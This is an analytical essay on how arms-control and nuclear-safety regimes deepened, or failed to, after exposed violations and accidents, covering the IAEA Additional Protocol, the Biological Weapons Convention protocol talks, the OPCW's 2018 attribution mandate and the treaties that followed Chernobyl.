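North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and the IAEA began its routine check of the country's first declaration. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. The IAEA analysed the plutonium and swabs from the equipment that had handled it, and both indicated several batches. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores and might hold evidence of how much plutonium the country had made.

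North Korea said the structures were military and refused access. Blix formally asked for a special inspection, and the Board demanded that North Korea allow one, a power it had never used before. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which also failed to make it comply. North Korea eventually froze its main plants after negotiations with the United States.

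This discrepancy could count as an example of routine work leading to deeper rules, since a scheduled check found it, but without Iraq the same inspections might well have found nothing wrong. Swabs of this kind, which reveal traces of nuclear work even in single particles, were new to the IAEA and had first been used in Iraq. The IAEA had also begun to make substantial use of national intelligence there, yet members of the Board still sat in stunned silence when the staff showed them the American photographs.

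South Africa posed the same problem as Iraq but was not hostile. It joined the NPT in July 1991 after operating enrichment plants outside any safeguards, and in September IAEA members asked Blix to verify that its declaration was complete. Inspectors found a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues count six weapons, while Kelley counts seven explosive devices. South Africa then let inspectors go to any relevant place and question former managers, which was much more access than the 1971 model required. With that access, the inspectors were able to conclude that nothing suggested missing nuclear material. The case showed that wide access worked, after narrow access had missed almost everything in Iraq.

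### Programme 93+2 and the committee of 1996–97

Blix asked a standing group of outside experts to re-examine safeguards, and they reported in April 1993. They recommended sampling the environment for traces of nuclear work, using far more sources of information, and borrowing rules for visiting suspect sites from the newly drafted Chemical Weapons Convention. The Board wanted to know what these measures would cost and whether they were legal. In December it endorsed a two-year study called Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed.

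Hooper explains that the name was a timetable. NPT members were due to meet in April and May 1995 to review the treaty and decide whether to extend it, and the IAEA's staff meant to report before then. They tested environmental sampling in field trials in twelve countries. They also sorted every proposal by its legal basis:

- **Measures possible under existing agreements.** These included environmental sampling at declared facilities, remote monitoring, and the use of commercial satellite images and published information.
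- **Measures that needed new legal authority.** These included wider access at short notice, reports on work that involved no nuclear material, and visas that let inspectors enter repeatedly.

The split mattered because the Board could adopt the first group itself. In March 1995 it endorsed the programme's general direction and stated that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. Later that year it accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access.

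For the second group, members considered whether the Board could reinterpret the old agreements. The staff advised against taking reinterpretation too far. Each agreement was a contract between the IAEA and one government, so the IAEA could not decide alone what the agreement meant. Governments could permit extra checks voluntarily, but they could withdraw that permission. The IAEA would need a further legal agreement with each government.

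The staff gave the Board a draft in June 1996. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. The approved text added three kinds of authority.

Under the Additional Protocol, governments must report on the whole chain of nuclear work, from uranium mines to waste, and on their plans for it. Their reports must cover research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of equipment.

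Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site. If they have a question or notice an inconsistency, they can also seek access to other nuclear-related places, and in principle to any location in the country. NTI (2021) lists provisions that matter to inspectors in practice, including multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and the use of satellite communications.

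*Sampling.* Inspectors can take environmental samples outside declared facilities.

The four questions from the beginning of this survey show where the system became deeper:

| Question | The 1971 model, as of 1991 | With an Additional Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|
| What must states do? | Report nuclear material, and plant designs shortly before use | Also report research, manufacturing, exports, mines, waste and plans |
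| Is it legally binding? | Yes | Yes, once a state has chosen to accept it |
| Who checks? | The IAEA, at agreed points in declared facilities | The IAEA, across whole sites and elsewhere to settle questions |
| Which states are inside? | NPT members with safeguards agreements | Only those that have also accepted a protocol |

The change was therefore deep for states that accepted the protocol, while other states were affected only by the Board's decisions under the old agreements. Negotiators also gave up a good deal. The United States wanted reports on dual-use equipment, but that proposal was dropped before the 1996 draft. They also left out routine reporting of equipment imports and systematic checks on exports. The export list was the one the Board had approved in 1993, so a voluntary promise became a legal duty without growing much in content. This only partly fits the expectation that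 a modest first step will deepen over time.

### How much did Iraq explain?

There are a few signs that governments were already moving in this direction, as we would expect if Iraq's violation was irrelevant. The IAEA had held the right to make special inspections for two decades. The NPT review conference of August and September 1990 ended without a final declaration, mainly because of disagreement over a nuclear test ban, but its safeguards committee had drafted wording that urged the IAEA to use its rights in full, including special inspections. Cheaper enrichment and plutonium technology was also making some choices in the 1971 model less sensible.

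However, none of this was a proposal for anything like the Additional Protocol. NPT members had held review conferences in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990, and the model agreement was unchanged after all four. The outside experts who recommended new measures in 1993 belonged to a group that had existed since 1975. I know of no earlier draft or mandate to suggest that Iraq merely sped up the part of the reform that went beyond the old agreements.

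South Africa and North Korea make the answer less certain. Even if Iraq had never invaded Kuwait, the IAEA would have faced the question in 1991 and 1992 of whether these two countries had declared all their nuclear material. South Africa's case alone might have led to a slower, more limited reform. But the three cases were not independent causes, because the IAEA exposed North Korea using methods it had learned in Iraq. Most plausibly, the reform needed a revealed violation, and the later cases kept it moving after the initial alarm had faded.

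A violation alone was not enough to strengthen inspections. India's 1974 nuclear test used technology obtained for peaceful purposes, and it led suppliers to form their export group but did not change the inspection model. In late 2003 Libya disclosed a secret programme with centrifuge technology and a weapon design from a Pakistani network. The Security Council responded in 2004 with resolution 1540, on keeping such weapons from non-state groups, but governments did not make the Additional Protocol compulsory. When violations deepen anything, it seems to be the part of the system whose failure they exposed.

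### Why it took six years

The formal negotiation took only about nine months, so most of the delay came earlier. The IAEA had to find out whether sampling worked and what it cost, and its lawyers had to decide what the old agreements allowed. Both tasks were necessary, because if governments had approved a text in 1992, it would have relied on untested methods.

The rest of the delay was political. Countries with large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, would bear most of the burden. Developing countries feared that money for inspections would come out of the technical help they received from the IAEA. Countries outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, wanted to be sure that the new rules would not apply to them. According to the researcher Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany at first stalled and changed its position only after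 President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership, Blix's persistence, and the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. The US government paid for the study, but the German episode gives some support to its praise of American leadership. Rosenthal and colleagues also mention that Iraq, having lost the war, could not influence the IAEA's deliberations. Iraq had perhaps the strongest reason of any government to object.

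The protocol's form probably helped as well. Governments could agree to the text in Vienna without accepting new inspections at home, because each country would decide later whether to sign. This made it much easier to reach consensus on a demanding text, but it also allowed the countries of most concern to stay out.

### Who has accepted it

Australia's protocol entered into force in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model. By March 2009, 85 countries without nuclear weapons had one in force. By 30 June 2025, the total was 144 countries (IAEA 2025). Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements of the NPT type. The other six, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, have protocols that differ a lot from the model. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026 (EEAS 2026), bringing the total to at least 146.

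Growth has slowed from about seven countries a year before 2009 to about three a year since, as one would expect once most willing countries have joined. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Most have little nuclear activity. In 2009 only six NPT members without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought one into force. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

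The holdouts have different reasons:

- Brazil says that the nuclear-weapon states should disarm further before countries like itself take on more duties. It also wants to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine.
- Argentina shares a bilateral inspection agency with Brazil, and both present it as an additional assurance.
- Egypt objects to accepting more checks while Israel remains outside the NPT.
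- Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol for a little over two years without ratifying it. It did so again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

States can bargain over the protocol, as Iran has done, only because it is optional. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution noting that inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). Verification of declared uranium falls under Iran's older duties, so even a universal protocol would not have settled the problem.

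When a country accepts the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all of its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both a safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For countries without a protocol, it can vouch only for the material they have declared.

### What the review conferences added

NPT members have reviewed the treaty every five years, with one delay for the pandemic, so we can see how a regular meeting handled a reform that a shock had started.

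The 1995 conference had the most effect, largely before it opened, because it gave Programme 93+2 its deadline. The Board endorsed the programme's direction in March, a few weeks before the conference. The deadline was unusually strong because members had to decide whether the treaty would continue at all. They extended the treaty indefinitely and agreed that the IAEA should become better able to detect undeclared activities. But the deadline produced only the easier half of the reform. The measures that needed new law took another two years, and Hooper regrets that the programme kept its name after the date had passed.

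In 2000 members endorsed the new protocol's measures in a final document. The 2005 conference ended without substantive agreement, but that September the IAEA's Board tightened a different rule, which exempts countries with very little nuclear material from most inspections. The Board judged the original exemption to be a weakness. Fifteen countries still had the old version at the end of 2024. Because the Board meets about five times a year and can act on a single subject, it did not have to wait for the conference to reach agreement.

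The 2010 conference succeeded and encouraged every member to bring an additional protocol into force. But it also noted that the decision belonged to each state, so the endorsement supporters gained came with written confirmation that holdouts were free to refuse.

The 2015 conference failed over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Neither dispute was about the protocol, but members adopt one document by consensus, so disagreement over one paragraph blocks the rest. The 2022 draft, which Hiroshima for Peace quotes, again called joining the protocol a "sovereign decision" and encouraged it, in wording that had barely changed in twelve years.

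At the 2026 conference, supporters presented a joint working paper on strengthening safeguards. The following month, the EU was still calling on the remaining countries to conclude protocols, as the 2010 conference had done. Since 2010, dozens of governments had accepted the protocol individually, including in years when the conferences failed.

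## Violations of the biological and chemical weapons bans

Iraq's hidden nuclear programme came to light in the 1990s. In the same decade, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, learned that the Soviet Union and Iraq had both run large secret biological weapons programmes. They negotiated over an inspection system for six and a half years without agreeing on one. In 2018, after a series of poison attacks, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took two days to give their inspectors a new power.

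### Two exposed programmes

Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol* that the biological convention left its members to police one another. A government with evidence of a breach could consult the suspect or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks on inspections, so he is well informed but not neutral.

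In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the Biological Weapons Convention's first review conference, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They kept giving that explanation until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that there had been offensive biological work at Sverdlovsk.

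Iraq told UN inspectors for four years that it had done only defensive research. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk. A few weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so most of this work did not violate the ban itself but did break a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

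### What the review conferences added

In 1986 the second review conference agreed that members would exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 the third conference added biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The exchange is not legally binding, nobody checks the reports, and in most years fewer than half of the members have sent one. Ward calls the results of these efforts "modest and mixed". Even this small gain was not due entirely to scheduled review, since the exchange of information on outbreaks looks like a response to Sverdlovsk.

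Some governments wanted the 1991 conference, held only two months after Iraq's nuclear admission, to open negotiations on a legally binding agreement. But the United States blocked the proposal, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. As a compromise, members set up a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was feasible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Ward considers their results vague and inconclusive, but says the exercise gave supporters a forum while they waited for American policy to change.

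The American position changed when Bill Clinton became president. His administration also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but it concluded that more openness might still deter cheating. In September 1994 a special conference of the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. Ward attributes support for this to the recent adoption of the Chemical Weapons Convention and to revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The revealed violations therefore helped start a negotiation, but only after an election had removed the main obstacle. Iraq's fullest admissions came the following summer, after the talks had begun, and there is little sign that they changed anyone's position.

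### Six years of negotiation

The group worked by consensus, so any government could withhold its support until its demands were met. Russia wanted permitted quantities and fixed definitions of terms such as "biological agent" and "hostile purposes". The convention bans biological work according to its purpose, and Ward believes Russia made these demands to protect illegal work. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

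Russia also tried to limit investigations. It first proposed that only the Security Council could authorise one, and later that investigators should not consider evidence from defectors. It opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans pointed out that this would exclude a case like Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation repeated the tainted meat explanation, years after Yeltsin's admission. Unlike defeated Iraq in the nuclear case, Russia could block the new rules.

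Many developing countries wanted the protocol to guarantee them technology and aid. Iran, India, Pakistan and China also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinates controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Western governments were divided too. The European Union wanted a system like the one for chemical weapons, with broad declarations and random inspections, while American agencies argued among themselves until 2000 about whether that model suited biology.

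According to *Washington and the BWC Protocol Negotiation*, members agreed at the 1996 review conference to finish the protocol before the next conference, in November 2001. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to meet that deadline by replacing a 343-page draft full of disputed passages with his own compromise text.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) contains his full statement, which relies mainly on a comparison with chemistry.

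The chemicals needed to make nerve agents come from a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Governments can therefore declare every such plant, inspectors can visit them all, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of such facilities, if not tens of thousands, and that the number changed all the time. Declarations would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared.

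Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. A randomly chosen facility has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit in a given year, and a cheating government would leave its weapons laboratory out of its declaration. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

He also objected that visits could expose commercial secrets and the American biological defence programme, which was the largest that any participant had described. He opposed the attacks on export controls and doubted that the United States could ratify the resulting agreement. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a review in Washington had found 37 problems with the draft.

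The sampling argument is strong against routine visits but much weaker against challenge investigations, in which inspectors go to a place that a government has named as suspect. The draft included both. Mahley himself said that the effects of a weapons programme, such as an outbreak, would be among the less ambiguous evidence of a threat. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether a system that could not verify compliance was still worth having as a deterrent. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision a huge mistake in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. Another witness, Leonard, told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would improve American security (testimony reported in Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

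The evidence is mixed on whether the protocol would have succeeded if the United States had accepted it. The Acronym Institute counted some fifty countries in favour of concluding the talks, nearly all of those taking part, although some diplomats suspected that a few had endorsed the text only because they expected the United States to block it. An official cited by Whitehair and Brugger said the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the protocol. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even with American support. In May, China, Pakistan and Iran had joined a statement listing "wide differences" over the text, and Russia and China had demanded that investigations of outbreaks be removed.

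Ward's evidence shows that the chairman's text would not have been adopted unchanged. An agreement might still have been possible, since he also recounts that similar compromise texts led to the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties after late concessions. American policy could also have been different. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated its policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have embraced the protocol.

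### From 2001 to the present working group

Another shock came in September and October 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The review conference opened in November, and on its last day the United States proposed ending the existing negotiating process, as Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. Members suspended the meeting for a year. The attack did not soften American opposition, and it gave the United States little reason to change its position, because one person with access to a laboratory is even harder to find through declarations and random visits than a state programme.

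For two decades afterwards, members met regularly without negotiating on verification. The 2022 review conference set up a working group on seven topics, listed in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and put compliance and verification back on the agenda. The group's draft would create two standing mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support international cooperation.

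CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates to the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. The group had five working days left before its mandate expired, in a session that the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* schedules for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

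The percentage makes the likely gain look larger than it is. Most of the agreed wording on verification lists what members might discuss later, so adopting it would not start any inspections. The two mechanisms would still be a real addition to a treaty with almost no institutions. Members would have created them at scheduled meetings rather than in response to an exposed violation.

### Syria and the inquiry that lapsed

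The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has had inspectors from the beginning, employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW had 193 member states by 2018. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared a stockpile, which the OPCW helped to eliminate, but chemical attacks continued.

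An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, created a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. The inquiry found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State responsible for others. In October 2017 it held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April.

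Russia, Syria's ally, then ended the inquiry. The mandate had an expiry date, so Russia only had to prevent its renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records the first veto, in an 11 to 2 vote on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report. A second American draft failed by the same margin on 16 November, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, and a last attempt by Japan failed on the day the mandate ran out. The deadline worked against agreement because the lapse suited Russia, the only veto holder with a reason to block renewal.

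### The vote of June 2018

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At the end of May, Britain and ten other governments requested a special session of the OPCW's members. It was the first special session at a member's request since 2002, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

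Britain proposed that the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five hostile amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, which received 19 to 23 votes each. On 27 June, 115 days after the Salisbury attack, members adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24. Those voting against included Russia, China, Iran and Syria, but also India and South Africa.

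The decision passed with 82 votes. It needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish in *Chemical weapons*. Had abstentions counted, the decision would have needed 88 votes and failed. The 82 states in favour were well under half of the membership.

OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the organisation's staff to work to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria wherever the fact-finding mission has found that use was likely. Elsewhere, staff can help to identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack happened asks. Britain could have asked for this help after the Salisbury attack, but a government that had gassed its own citizens would not ask for it.

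It is hard to tell how much the session owed to the Salisbury attack and how much to the end of the Syrian inquiry. The Trench presents the session as a response to the Russian veto, and the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the missing attribution a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. But the gap had existed for six months before anyone requested a session, and an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April had added to the pressure. Most likely, the end of the inquiry created the need, and Salisbury gave a government with many allies a strong reason to act on it.

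Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame to a state, and other opponents said the change needed a formal amendment. In November 2018 supporters also had to outvote the opponents on the budget, by 99 to 27. The new team began work in 2019. According to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Syria refused the team's coordinator a visa. The team still concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017.

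### New agents on the control list

The Salisbury poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. Novichoks were missing from Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Using any toxic chemical as a weapon was already illegal, but listing a chemical in Schedule 1 also limits how much of it members may make and requires them to declare it and accept inspections.

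In April 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers, writing for the review conference due that November, noted that every chemical on Schedule 1 had been public knowledge for more than 35 years and warned that members risked being surprised. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Salisbury agent and its relatives to the schedule. Kenneth Ward, then the American ambassador to the OPCW, presented the case.

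Russia first objected, then proposed additions of its own, and in September 2019 dropped the part that was blocking a deal. On 27 November members adopted both proposals together by consensus, with a single fall of the gavel and spontaneous applause, according to the CBW Events observer in the room. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that the changes would bind every member 180 days after formal notice, without any government having to ratify them. The mechanism resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

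### Why the results differed

The two cases differ in at least four ways that could explain the outcome.

| | Biological protocol, 2001 | OPCW power to name perpetrators, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus, then ratification by each state | Two thirds of votes cast, no ratification |
| Existing inspectorate | None | Inspectors at work since 1997 |
| Ability to verify | Poor for hidden programmes, better for outbreaks | Good for attacks that had already happened |
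| Strongest states | United States rejected the text; Russia and China opposed key parts | United States in favour; Russia and China against |

A revealed violation does not reliably make an agreement deeper. The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger than anything inspectors found in Iraq, and the government responsible admitted it, yet the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

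The contrast cannot show which of the four differences mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured the chemical case. The two groups also attempted different things. The biological negotiators wanted to build an organisation and open laboratories in every member state to inspection, while the OPCW's members gave an existing staff one more task. A voting rule might have let the fifty or so supporters adopt the protocol in 2001, but it would not have made the United States, Russia or China join.

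Two OPCW meetings in 2018 allow a closer comparison, because the organisation had the same members and inspectors at both. In June a special session voted to strengthen the checks. In November the scheduled review conference ended without a final report, which required consensus, and France and Russia read out rival declarations for 57 and 26 states respectively. This suggests that the voting rule mattered, although the dispute over the June decision was also one of the main reasons the November conference failed.

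Consensus decision-making did not prevent the 2019 changes to the chemical weapons lists, because Russia got something it wanted in return. Nor did it prevent the IAEA's Board from approving the Additional Protocol. Unlike the biological convention, the IAEA and the OPCW had permanent staff who could test a measure, estimate its cost and present it to governments. But governments probably created inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical plants partly because those were easier to check. The biological case therefore cannot show how much the lack of an inspectorate mattered, as distinct from the difficulty of checking that helped to prevent one.

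## Three nuclear accidents and the treaties that did or did not follow

Civil nuclear power allows a closer comparison than the weapons bans do, because the three serious accidents happened in one industry and governments could turn to the same body, the IAEA, each time. Three Mile Island in 1979 led to guidelines. Chernobyl in 1986 led to two treaties within five months and contributed to a third eight years later. Fukushima in 2011 led to a declaration with no legal force.

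### Three Mile Island and the guidelines

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, according to the newsletter The Option Space. American regulators changed their rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and shared the results among them, putting poor performers under pressure from their peers.

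The IAEA had played only a minor part in emergency planning before the accident, and the measures it introduced afterwards were all voluntary. In June 1979 its Board added mutual emergency assistance and the exchange of safety information to its programme. From 1982 a government could invite an IAEA team to review how a plant was run, and in 1983 the agency set up a system for reporting incidents.

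The Option Space attributes the lack of a treaty to the lack of harm abroad. It argues that the accident exposed failures the United States could fix at home, so other governments learned from it but did not press for new agreements. This is only partly right, because the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly proposed a convention on nuclear safety co-operation and emergency assistance. The proposal is mentioned in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of articles largely by lawyers and officials. Other governments agreed that a binding agreement would be useful but expected it to take a long time. They had some reason to expect this, since an earlier attempt at a treaty on emergency assistance had failed in the 1960s. They chose to write advisory texts first, which negotiators could perhaps turn into a treaty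 later.

A group of experts met in June 1982, and the IAEA's Board approved the group's recommendations that September, according to the foreword of the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in January 1984 and on reporting accidents a year later. The assistance guidelines already covered contact points, joint contingency plans and confidential information, which all reappeared in the treaties of 1986.

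The Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines on reporting. Fifteen months after they appeared, the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident.

### How governments wrote two treaties in five months

Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden had pressed it. From then on the negotiations moved quickly:

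- **21 May.** The IAEA's Board decided that government experts should urgently draft two agreements, on early notification and on assistance.
- **21 July to 15 August.** Experts from 62 states met in Vienna under a Dutch chairman, divided the work among three groups and agreed both texts by consensus.
- **25 to 29 August.** Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign colleagues at a separate meeting.
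- **22 September.** The Board sent the texts to a special session of the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit.
- **26 September.** The conference adopted both conventions without a vote, and 50 states signed them the same day.

The guidelines saved time. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the guidelines on reporting had served as the basis for the notification convention. The IAEA also gave officials a staff and a meeting place, and the Option Space argues that without it governments would have spent years arguing over who should convene them. The state at fault did not stand in the way either. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, whereas Russia resisted investigations in the later talks on biological weapons.

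The experts disagreed most over which accidents a state would have to report. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reproduces the rival proposals and the record of the meeting's last day. Iran wanted the duty to report to cover nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted it to apply whenever a government took emergency measures to protect its people, even if no radiation had crossed the border. Some experts replied that this went beyond the Board's mandate.

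Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The chairman then offered a separate article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty to notify does not cover. The United States and the other nuclear-weapon states accepted this. Sweden's expert agreed "only with the greatest reluctance" to leave weapons out of the binding part. Italy refused to join the consensus on the scope and reserved its position until the special session.

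### What the 1986 conventions require

The Early Notification Convention requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state must tell those that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures taken, and update this information as the emergency develops. Every member must name a contact point, and the IAEA must keep its own available at all times.

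The Assistance Convention does not oblige states to help, but a state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can assist and on what terms. The rest of the convention settles questions that would otherwise cause delay in an emergency, such as who directs foreign teams, who pays, and whether local courts can try the helpers.

The notification duty covers any nuclear reactor, and Moser, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume, concludes that it makes no difference whether the reactor is civil or military. The common claim that these treaties leave out the military is therefore too broad. The binding duty does not cover weapons or weapons tests, although the five nuclear-weapon states made a political promise to report accidents involving them.

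A more serious weakness is that the state where the accident happens judges whether it could matter to other countries. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet inquiry, said officials had been slow to disclose the accident because they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would spread abroad. If that was true, the convention might not have required an earlier warning. Italy had objected to this weakness before the text was final. The conference sent the Board all proposals for a stricter duty for later discussion.

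Neither treaty required the Soviet Union to pay compensation. West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet government replied that the restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed to establish liability. The second point was largely correct. Even in January 1989, the existing liability treaties covered only 142 of the world's 414 power reactors, and none of the 56 in the Soviet Union. Governments linked the two main liability treaties in 1988, and in 1997 they revised one of them and adopted a new convention on supplementary compensation. These changes came too late to compensate farmers for their losses in 1986.

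The notification convention needed only three consents, and it took effect on 27 October, after the third. Several governments had said they would apply the conventions even before they took effect, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986). By the measures used earlier, this was deepening, because a voluntary practice had become a legal duty. But the duty demanded little of governments, which had to report accidents but did not have to make their reactors safer.

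### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

People had been suggesting an international treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s. Binding international rules had long covered ships and aircraft, but a power station stays in one country, and governments regarded its safety as their own business. Chernobyl weakened that view but did not overturn it. In 1988 the IAEA's members approved revised safety standards, which remained advisory.

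The treaty's political origins date from 1990, four years after Chernobyl, when the members of the European Community proposed a conference on the future of nuclear safety as a contribution to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. At the conference, in September 1991, the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the group that drafted it, traces it to a wish "to prevent rather than cure". She also notes that the article on existing reactors was clearly directed at plants in central Europe and the former Soviet Union that fell short of the treaty's requirements. So Chernobyl and the planned conference both contributed to the treaty: the accident left a worry that the conference later took up.

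About 100 experts from 45 countries needed seven meetings over two years to agree on a draft. They took most of its content from *Safety Fundamentals*, an IAEA document that already set out an international consensus on regulating and running reactors. The drafting took so long because two camps disagreed.

The first camp was mainly European countries with few or no nuclear plants. They wanted the treaty to cover the whole civil nuclear industry, including waste, with detailed standards that members could add over time. Some wanted the IAEA to run compulsory safety controls. The second camp was regulators and technical officials from countries with large nuclear programmes. They wanted a single text that covered only power plants, set out broad principles and imposed no outside controls. Developing countries and China also wanted the treaty to promise technical help, which the richer countries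 resisted.

The second camp got nearly everything it wanted. In return, governments used the preamble to promise the first camp a later treaty on radioactive waste, which they adopted in 1997.

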